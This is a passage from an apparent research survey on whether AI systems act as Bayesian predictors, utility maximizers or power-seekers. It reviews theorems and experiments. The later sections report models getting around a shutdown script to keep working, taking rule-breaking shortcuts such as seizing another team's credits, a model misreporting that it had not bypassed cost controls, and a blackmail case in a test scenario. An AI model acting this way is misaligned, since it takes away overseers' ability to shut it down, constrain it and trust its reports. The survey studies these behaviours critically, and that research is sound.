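So loss on relevant text is a good guide to ability, at least among models of that period. The theory implied that ability should rise as compression improves, but it did not imply a linear relationship, which can't continue indefinitely because scores stop at 100%. The correlation also doesn't show that compression causes ability, since more data and computation improve both. The study covered only base models, which have been trained only to predict text. The models people use today are trained much further, and further training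 on conversations makes a model worse as a general compressor.

### Training on random programs

A more direct way to approximate Solomonoff's predictor is to train a network on the data that define his prior. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs in a variant of the BF language, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs. In theory, such a network would converge to Solomonoff's predictor given unlimited data, capacity and running time, and training that found the best parameters.

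Nobody can compute the ideal predictor, so the researchers first trained and tested networks on a simpler family of sources, in which the odds of the next bit depend on a limited number of previous bits. An exact Bayesian predictor exists for this family. The largest transformers matched it almost perfectly on sequences of 256 bits but failed on sequences of 1,024 bits, where the LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, performed better. The match is strong evidence that gradient descent can produce Bayesian prediction, but the failure shows that a network can match the Bayesian predictor on shorter sequences without learning a rule that works on longer ones.

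The best available benchmark for networks trained on random programs was a loose bound calculated from the length of each hidden program. All the networks beat it, and they did worse on the outputs of longer programs, as the theory would suggest. Transformers trained this way also improved on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but only slightly, probably because random programs rarely do anything that people care about.

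A forum post, *llm in context learning as approximating solomonoff*, reversed the experiment by giving 10,000 random-program outputs to GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on ordinary text. The models easily beat simple statistical predictors and came fairly close to a transformer trained for the task. But larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better, and the post's author remained unsure whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that happens to work. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) offers proofs that they do approximate it, but the proofs depend on interpreting loss minimization as a search for shorter programs, and that interpretation is much of what is in dispute.

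### Learning from examples in a prompt

If someone gives a language model a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, it will usually supply the French. Its parameters do not change. This is called in-context learning, and Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed an explanation that fits the mixture argument. Documents tend to stick to a topic and format, so predicting them well requires inferring the hidden concept behind each one. A prompt full of examples also has a hidden concept, and the model infers it in the same way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends this account from toy settings to large models. As an equation, the idea is

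$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output and $c$ a possible concept.

Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with hidden concepts of this kind, and both transformers and LSTMs trained on it learned in context. The networks also reproduced some quirks of large language models, including sensitivity to the order of examples. An ideal Bayesian would ignore order when it carries no information, so this sensitivity suggested that the networks might not be fully Bayesian.

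### The martingale test

Suppose a coin has landed heads 7 times in 10 tosses, and a Bayesian began by thinking every bias equally likely. The probability of heads on the next toss is then $(7+1)/(10+2) = 2/3$, whatever order the tosses came in. Now let the Bayesian imagine one more toss before predicting. With probability 2/3 it is heads and the prediction rises to 9/13, and with probability 1/3 it is tails and the prediction falls to 8/13. The average is

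$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{9}{13} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{8}{13} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

so imagining data changes nothing on average. This is the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain its importance with a drug trial. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to simulate the rest. If the simulated patients shift the expected result, the model has produced evidence out of nothing.

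Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, up to GPT-4, on coin tosses, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease. They gave each model some data, had it generate more, and compared the results with those of a Bayesian predictor.

After 50 real tosses, most models passed the checks when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100 more. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on the bell-curve data, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient data. Falck and colleagues also measured how fast uncertainty shrank as the models saw more tosses. It shrank more slowly than it should for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data.

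They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Assuming a different prior would not change this conclusion, because after this many observations any reasonable prior for independent tosses gives nearly the same answer. To allow for small errors, they focused on short runs and removed outliers, since a model that makes an error on 1% of steps has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps.

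The test also assumes that the model treats order as irrelevant. Internet text contains many sequences in which order matters, so even a perfect Bayesian predictor of that text would give some weight to trends and could fail the test. That weight should shrink as a random-looking sequence gets longer, so it probably doesn't explain all of the drift.

### How much the violations cost

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* replies that the theory predicts Bayesian behavior only at the lowest possible loss, so the violations show how far real models are from that minimum. This is correct, but unless the theory limits that distance, no experiment could count against it.

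In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models are not exact Bayesians and measure how many more bits a model needs to encode the data than a Bayesian would. They prove that the average excess for a single ordering of the examples equals the excess that remains after averaging the model's predictions over all orderings, plus the extra bits that come from using only one ordering.

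With 256 examples, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.020 bits more per coin toss than the Bayesian predictor, and the 14-billion-parameter version needed 0.011 bits more. A fair toss takes 1 bit to encode, so the excess is one or two percent. Chlon and colleagues mixed in 1% uniform guessing for these figures to rule out probabilities near zero.

At 256 examples, however, counting frequencies gives almost the same predictions as Bayesian inference, so small samples are a better test. With four examples of a four-symbol source, the models' order-averaged predictions were about 0.8 bits closer to the Bayesian answer than to raw frequencies, which give zero probability to any symbol that has not appeared. The predictions were about as close to the rule of adding one to every count as to the Bayesian answer, but that rule is Bayesian inference with a uniform prior.

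Much of the order sensitivity came from the part of a transformer that encodes each token's position. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at each example, the variation between orderings fell about 21-fold. Small transformers trained without position information had essentially none. The effect of ordering on performance also depended on the task. On a standard multiple-choice exam, averaging over 16 orderings did not significantly change accuracy. When the models answered questions from a set of retrieved passages, averaging saved about 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.014 for Llama 3.1-8B.

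This is a good defense of a weaker claim, that language models predict real data almost as well as a Bayesian would in simple settings. It doesn't answer the drug-trial objection, because Chlon and colleagues scored predictions of data from outside the model, while Falck and colleagues found the worst drift when models continued from their own outputs. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) raises the same concern about using models to stand in for people in social science research.

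It is unknown how closely the leading models of 2026 match an ideal Bayesian predictor, because the newest models in either set of experiments, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, date from 2024. Greater capability may not have closed the gap, since in the coin experiments GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the largest GPT-3. Falck and colleagues suspected that the cause was the extra training that teaches models to follow instructions. The mixture argument covers only training to predict data, so it gives no reason to expect Bayesian behavior to survive later training toward other goals.

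## Do trained systems behave as if they maximize a utility function?

Later training rewards models for reaching goals, and expected utility theory is the usual formalism for an agent with goals. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent maximizes expected utility if it always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. No developer writes such a function into a language model, but several AI safety researchers predicted that capable systems would come to behave as if they had one.

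### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the central theorem in the 1940s. It assumes four axioms about an agent's preferences over lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
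3. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and likewise for any other odds.

An agent satisfies all four exactly when some function $U$ exists such that the agent ranks every lottery $L$ by

$$U(L) = \sum_i p_i\, U(o_i)$$

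where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $o_i$. Continuity supplies the numbers. Give a car a utility of 1 and no prize a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a bicycle and a 30% chance of the car, the bicycle has a utility of 0.3. Independence then allows a 30% chance of the car to stand in for the bicycle inside any larger lottery, so every lottery reduces to a single probability of winning the car.

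The theorem describes preferences at one moment, and it gives no reason why a real agent should satisfy the axioms.

### From money pumps to machines

The usual reason for obeying the axioms of expected utility is that violating them costs money. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* retells an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. If they start in San Jose with \$300 and will pay \$20 for a taxi to each city they prefer, three rides bring them back to San Jose with \$240, and after fifteen rides they have nothing left. Philosophers call this a money pump. The taxi rides are a "dominated strategy" because staying put would have been better by the traveler's own standards.

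Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that an agent is wasting something it values if no consistent utility function fits its choices. More capable systems should waste less, so by this argument they should look more and more like expected-utility maximizers. Much of the formal work on power-seeking assumes such agents.

Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion, read literally, forbids nothing. A utility function can depend on the whole history of the world, and one can always define

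$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \text{ is what actually happened} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The taxi passenger maximizes this function perfectly. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that coherence is consistent with any behavior. The claim that an agent maximizes a utility function becomes testable only when someone limits what the function may depend on, for example to the passenger's city and bank balance. That limit is an assumption about what the agent cares about and does not follow from the theorem.

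The theorems that people cite as coherence theorems prove that an agent satisfying certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of them proves that every other agent will pursue dominated strategies.

Completeness is the axiom most open to this objection. Suppose an agent has no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Kyoto, and still has none when \$10 is added to the Rome trip. (If the agent were exactly indifferent, the extra \$10 would make it prefer Rome.) It could swap Rome plus \$10 for Kyoto, then Kyoto for plain Rome, and end up \$10 poorer. But it can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up, in which case it refuses the second swap and keeps Kyoto.

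After a single run, the agent looks as if it had ranked Kyoto at least as high as Rome plus \$10 all along. But if the offers had come in a different order, it might have settled on Rome, so a utility function fitted to the first run would poorly predict the agent's choices in the second.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah that the arguments describe a pressure on systems, even if they do not prove where a system ends up. Training is the obvious source of that pressure. If a system wastes time or money and earns less reward as a result, gradient descent changes the parameters responsible. This is the most plausible version of the argument, but training penalizes only waste that lowers the reward, and only in the situations it covers. It should make a coding agent economical with its computing budget, but it puts hardly any pressure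 on the same model to hold views about pets, elections and foreign aid that form one consistent ranking.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such a ranking in 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders to get a probability for each choice. Then they gave every outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, chosen to fit

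$$P(\text{picks } x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

The standard normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi$ converts a difference in utility into a probability. If the utility of $x$ is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should pick $x$ about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form cycles like the taxi passenger's, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, as the theorem requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

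Coherence arguments implied this trend in advance, and people who thought language models only echo scattered opinions would not have expected it. But the arguments didn't imply a rate, and avoiding waste, the cause they propose, may not be the actual one. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have increasingly similar utilities, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the reason.

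One of their results is even a sign of inconsistency. When they offered models a choice between \$1,000 now and another sum later, larger models' answers more closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay of $n$ months divides a reward's value by $1 + kn$. With $k = 0.2$, an agent prefers \$1,100 in 13 months to \$1,000 in 12. A year later it prefers the \$1,000, which it can have immediately, because it now values \$1,100 a month away at only \$917. A trader could charge such an agent a fee each time it switches.

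### How much depends on the question

Mazeika and colleagues' most widely noticed finding was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries using two answer scales. GPT-4o again favored some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it selected "no preference" every time on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

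GPT-4o's ranking depended on the format, but this does not show that the model contradicts itself within either format, because valuing all lives equally is coherent. GPT-4o may also have learned to give the acceptable answer whenever one is available. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences if asked outright.

Forced choices also cannot show that preferences are complete, because they exclude answers that could reveal the incompleteness Thornley's objection relies on. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their stated preferences, they did so for 48% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model.

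A utility function should also extend to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and built a seven-rung ladder around each, with three worse versions and three better ones. They then had models compare every rung of 100 ladders with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with a consistent utility function should choose a higher rung over a given alternative at least as often as a lower one. Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the resulting curves never dipped as the rungs improved. Yet when the models compared two rungs directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time.

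| Model | Curves without a dip, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Consistency did not rise steadily with size within the GPT-5.4 family. Reasoning greatly improved it in those models but reduced it in GLM-4.5. The curves mostly rose, but one small dip was enough to fail a whole curve. A model could also pass by giving the same answer for every rung, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best score, had notably flat curves. The results are therefore evidence against a precise utility function that covers new cases, but not against rough preferences that usually run in the expected direction.

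### Acting on preferences

A consistent ranking matters more if it affects what a model does. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Some weaker models strongly tended to pick whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Leaving those models out weakened the correlation to −0.60 for questions and to a statistically insignificant −0.25 for professional tasks. More capable models also avoided tedious work more, a tendency that developers have no obvious reason to reward.

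In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (February 2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues reported a broader test at the UK's AI Security Institute. They measured five models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations, using both pairwise choices and direct rankings. The two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. Preferences also matched the advice the models gave users about where to donate (0.94 to 0.98), but asking a model which recipient it prefers is nearly the same as asking it which one to donate to. The models' refusals are more informative because nobody had asked them to act on their preferences. All five refused more often to give advice involving recipients they ranked low (0.57 to 0.83).

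The effects on performance were much weaker. Slama and colleagues gave the models a reading test in which correct answers would supposedly earn money for a particular recipient. Two models scored higher for recipients they preferred, one tended to score lower for them, and two showed no significant relationship. The clearest effect was an increase from 88.9% to 89.5%. They found no effect on longer tasks involving web searches and hacking challenges, but they had too few runs to detect a small one.

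Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested more directly whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. Their fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Language models that could not see the promise judged the work, and preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognize it.

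An agent that believed the promise and maximized the fitted utilities would have tried harder for the outcomes it ranked highly. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may override such preferences, since developers want equally good work whoever benefits. However, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that earns a donation depends on who receives the money. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' final-round choices in economic games with predictions from their survey answers, and finds that the two differ most consistently in the player's own payoff. Overall, the fitted utilities predict what models say and recommend much better than they predict how hard models work.

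### When models fail

Coherence arguments also suggest how a capable system would fail, which is by consistently pursuing the wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same tasks at least 30 times. They split the error into bias, which is the error of the average answer, and variance, which is the scatter around that average. Their measure is

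$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

A coding model that always fails a certain test has an error-incoherence of 0 on that test. If it fails 4 times in 10, the mean squared error is 0.4, of which $0.4^2 = 0.16$ is squared bias and 0.24 is variance, so its error-incoherence is $0.24/0.4 = 0.6$.

In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Question difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because answers to the same question were more scattered after longer than usual reasoning, though about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were as scattered or more so. Allowing more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet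 4, so these results are compatible with Ajayi and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.4 was more consistent when reasoning was switched on.

A system with a fixed goal can still make scattered errors, just as a chess beginner who only wants to win will lose in a different way each time. Error-incoherence can also rise just because a model improves. If the coding model fails its test only 1 time in 10, its error-incoherence rises to 0.9. Improved accuracy cannot explain the effect of longer reasoning within a question, where accuracy barely changed, but it makes comparisons between weak and strong models harder to interpret.

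Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks had no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They worry that where such a mismatch exists, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong objective more reliably.

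## Do AI systems seek power as the theorems suggest?

People could try to switch off an AI system that reliably pursued the wrong objective, but according to the instrumental convergence thesis, a capable system would probably try to stop them, almost whatever its objective was. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in 2012. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off. These arguments were informal, so it was unclear how many goals they covered. Later theorems give exact answers for simple mathematical worlds, and researchers have begun to test language models for the behavior the thesis describes.

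### Power as average optimal value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, worked with Markov decision processes that have finitely many states, all visible to the agent. They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measured it by averaging over reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

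Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward that an optimal agent can expect from state $s$ onward under the reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over a distribution of reward functions. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

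Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to shutdown and the other to a hallway with three rooms. The agent can never leave shutdown or a room once it enters. Each state's reward is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three, because an optimal agent picks the best room. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so an agent that cares only about where it ends up will avoid shutdown 3 times in 4.

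Nobody knows what distribution the reward functions of future agents will have, so Turner and colleagues replaced the probability with a count of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the end states. For example, the rewards 10, 5, 2 and 0 can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of these relabelings, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whatever the starting numbers, at least as many relabelings support it as contradict it.

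Their two central theorems use this count.

1. If one state offers more options than another, it has at least as much power for most reward functions. "More options" means that, after some states swap labels, the possible futures from the first state include a copy of all those from the second.
2. If two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and the first part contains a copy of the second in the same sense, then for most reward functions the first action is at least as likely to be optimal.

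Modelers usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, and nearly any other region of the environment contains an equivalent state. Turner and colleagues proved that agents that maximize long-run average reward tend not to end up in any given state of this kind, and concluded that such agents would tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, where touching a ghost ends the game, most reward functions favor staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's actual score. The paper also describes an environment in which seeking power is a detour under most reward functions. It only conjectures that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

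### From optimal agents to trained ones

Trained systems rarely follow optimal policies in complex environments. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that the argument also holds for non-optimal decision procedures, provided that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect them. Suppose each setting that leads to shutdown has $n$ relabelings that lead to something else, and different settings share no relabelings. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead away from shutdown as toward it. In the example with three rooms, $n$ is 3, because shutdown's reward can be swapped with any room's. A simple trial-and-error learner also meets a condition of this kind, but a program that makes the same choice under every setting does not.

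Turner and Tadepalli illustrated the idea with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. The deep Q-network never learned to leave the first room, so no change to the reward function could send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, could probably be redirected to places throughout the level. They inferred that better training methods are generally easier to redirect. They wrote that if different reward functions also instill different goals, their theory predicts that advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking policies for most settings of the reward function. They published this prediction before the experiments on language models described below. It predicts a tendency toward power-seeking but not how often it will occur, and it applies to most settings of the reward function, while developers choose only a few.

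Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed trained agents more directly in 2023. Thorstad (2026) explains their argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They consider an agent that behaves optimally on the states it saw in training and then meets a new one, where it can shut down or move on to other unfamiliar states. They assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. If the agent is patient enough, swapping two rewards turns any such function that favors shutdown into one that favors continuing. The more states the agent can reach by continuing, the more of these swaps are possible, so with enough states the probability of shutdown can be made as small as one likes.

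Thorstad objects that training does constrain behavior in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if its training data included none. Treating all the reward functions that fit the training data as equally likely repeats the mistake of using the no-free-lunch theorem as a forecast. Without that assumption, the proof fails, but it doesn't follow that networks generalize toward accepting shutdown. A bias toward simple patterns could just as well favor a simple goal like "finish the task", which gives a system a reason to keep running.

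### Do relabelings say anything about real agents?

Turner has since criticized the original approach. In an online debate about the first paper, another researcher objected that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, so studying it would mislead people about trained systems. Turner replied that optimal agents were a reasonable simplification to start from, but later called it a serious error to dismiss the objection. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that plan using an internal utility function. Turner also says the first paper was wrong to treat reward as what a trained agent pursues.

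In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent acts on the values it has, so counting the ways those values could be reassigned among its options reveals little about what it will do. Someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would favor robbery, but the possible swap is no reason to expect a robbery. Adding blackmail and murder as options increases the number of reassignments that favor crime without making crime more likely. Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this. They wrote that the count describes what to expect without prior information, and that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, though they thought it might be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

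The count also depends on how the modeler divides up the world. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If nine of these states replace shutdown in the junction example, there are twelve possible end states. The chance that the best one is in Dreamland is 9 in 12, or 3 in 4, whereas the original example gave a 3 in 4 chance that the agent would avoid shutdown. If real agents behaved this way, designers could easily fix shutdown resistance by replacing shutdown with Dreamland. It is much more likely that real agents would treat nine kinds of sheep-counting as no better than one, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to their behavior. Universal intelligence had a similar problem, because its ranking of agents depended on the choice of reference computer.

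Thorstad's third complaint is that even if the theorems prove that agents avoid shutdown, this doesn't show that they would disempower humanity. In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent that puts itself in a better position to save the whales is seeking power. Money is useful for nearly every human goal, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they have other values too. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. Gallow adds that disempowering people might reduce those options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

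In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more modest version of the thesis. Tarsney assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and faces a tree of choices and chance events. The agent's goals need not be rewards added up over time. Power is useful for most final goals in this setting, but Tarsney proves that no such notion of power can rank every pair of options. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals may be unable to say whether it would get more power from controlling a power station or a newspaper. The thesis predicts behavior better when an agent has a good chance at absolute or near-absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal.

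No experiment has put a language model in that position, but researchers can test Russell's coffee argument by giving a system an ordinary task and seeing whether it avoids shutdown or takes resources to help it finish.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to solve math problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the script and kept solving problems in about nine out of ten runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown almost eliminated the behavior in o3 and GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in most runs.

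The models also had instructions to finish the problems, which may explain their resistance even though it appears to support the thesis, including Turner and Tadepalli's expectation that more capable systems would show the behavior more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) clarified the instructions in this environment, and the resistance disappeared. According to Thorstad, the three models tested stopped resisting when told either that they could comply by requesting the next problem as usual or that the shutdown would wipe them out so that a more capable system could replace them. A system that valued its own survival should have resisted harder when told it would be wiped out. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous and conflicting instructions had caused the original behavior, although they warned that resistance could return in a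 modified environment.

The effect of clear instructions also bears on a shutdown theorem by Elliott Thornley. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen if its shutdown button stayed unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent to ignoring the request. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. Most of the models in these experiments also tended to comply when given clear instructions, unlike the agent in Thornley's theorem.

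In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute warned that researchers were reading too much into experiments of this kind. They compared the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, which relied on striking anecdotes. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed recordings of a chimp called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting its signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in studies of AI "scheming", many of which lack control conditions and some of which nearly require the bad behavior. In one widely reported case, a model blackmailed an employee after finding evidence of an affair in emails, but the scenario had ruled out other ways of reaching its goal.

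One proposed control for the shutdown result is to tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that a different dessert is better. If its recommendations waver between the two, nobody would take that as evidence that the model threatens humanity, even though the instructions conflict in the same way as in the shutdown test.

### Shortcuts in office work

Some later work has better controls. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic jobs on simulated computers, such as keeping a cloud service within budget or submitting analyses before the machine goes out of service. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, which usually broke the rules. In the budget job, the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each job had eight versions, and every model ran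 three times on each version, for 1,680 runs in total. A program checked the files and system state to see whether a model had used the shortcut, so the result didn't depend on interpreting the model's stated reasoning.

Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. The other eight models together did so in 2.2%, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The table shows how much the rate changed when the researchers altered one feature of the jobs.

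| Change to the job | Effect on shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Official procedure no longer works | +15.7 |
| Rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Rules on the shortcut are vague | +4.8 |
| Permitted shortcut no longer helps | −7.6 |

Telling models that the job was critical, or adding an existential threat to the scenario, had no comparable effect. Models usually tried the official procedure first and turned to the shortcut only when they got stuck. Even then, most left the job unfinished, and they completed only 12.0% of the jobs when the official procedure was blocked. When they were 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took 500 from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped.

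A few models misdescribed their actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, modified cost controls and then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. Only 11 transcripts contained clear signs that a model suspected it was being tested, although a model could suspect this without writing it down.

In a follow-up, the researchers tested the two Gemini models on the three jobs with the most shortcuts, again blocking the official procedure. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. That fell to 4 of 18 with any one of three changes: a reminder of the policy, a prompt that spelled out the rule for the particular job, or an approved way to report being stuck.

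Prompts have an even larger effect when models only have to write an answer. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on 76 written scenarios about behaviors such as evading shutdown, copying themselves and deceiving people. One short addition to the prompt encouraged the models to complete the objective without interruption, and another forbade deception, replication and resistance to shutdown. A second language model judged whether each answer showed instrumental behavior.

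| Qwen3 model | Rate with the encouraging addition | Rate with the forbidding addition |
|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91% | 23.53% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% |
| 30B Base | 60.00% | 25.35% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% |

Hoscilowicz takes these swings as evidence against stable internal goals. They are at least evidence that the models follow instructions, since the encouraging addition was more or less a request for the behavior. The gap between 2.82% and 4.23% amounts to about one answer, so the table can't support fine comparisons between model sizes.

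### What the theorems got right

The theorems correctly suggested one trend, that models would take shortcuts more often when the shortcuts were useful, and most often when nothing else would finish the task. The best evidence is the comparison between useful and useless shortcuts, because the rules permitted both. But anyone who thought models were trying to complete their tasks would have predicted the same thing without the theorems.

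The theorems did not predict the rates and do not explain the differences between models. In the theorems, an agent's tendencies follow from the structure of its environment. All ten models in *Instrumental Choices* worked in the same environments, yet their rates ranged from zero to 17.3%, so the difference must come mostly from how developers built and trained them. Nor did the behavior simply increase with capability, as one might have expected from Turner and Tadepalli's argument. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the most capable models in the test. Turner and Tadepalli could fairly reply that their prediction concerned most possible reward functions and that developers deliberately choose unusual ones, but then low rates can hardly count against the theory.

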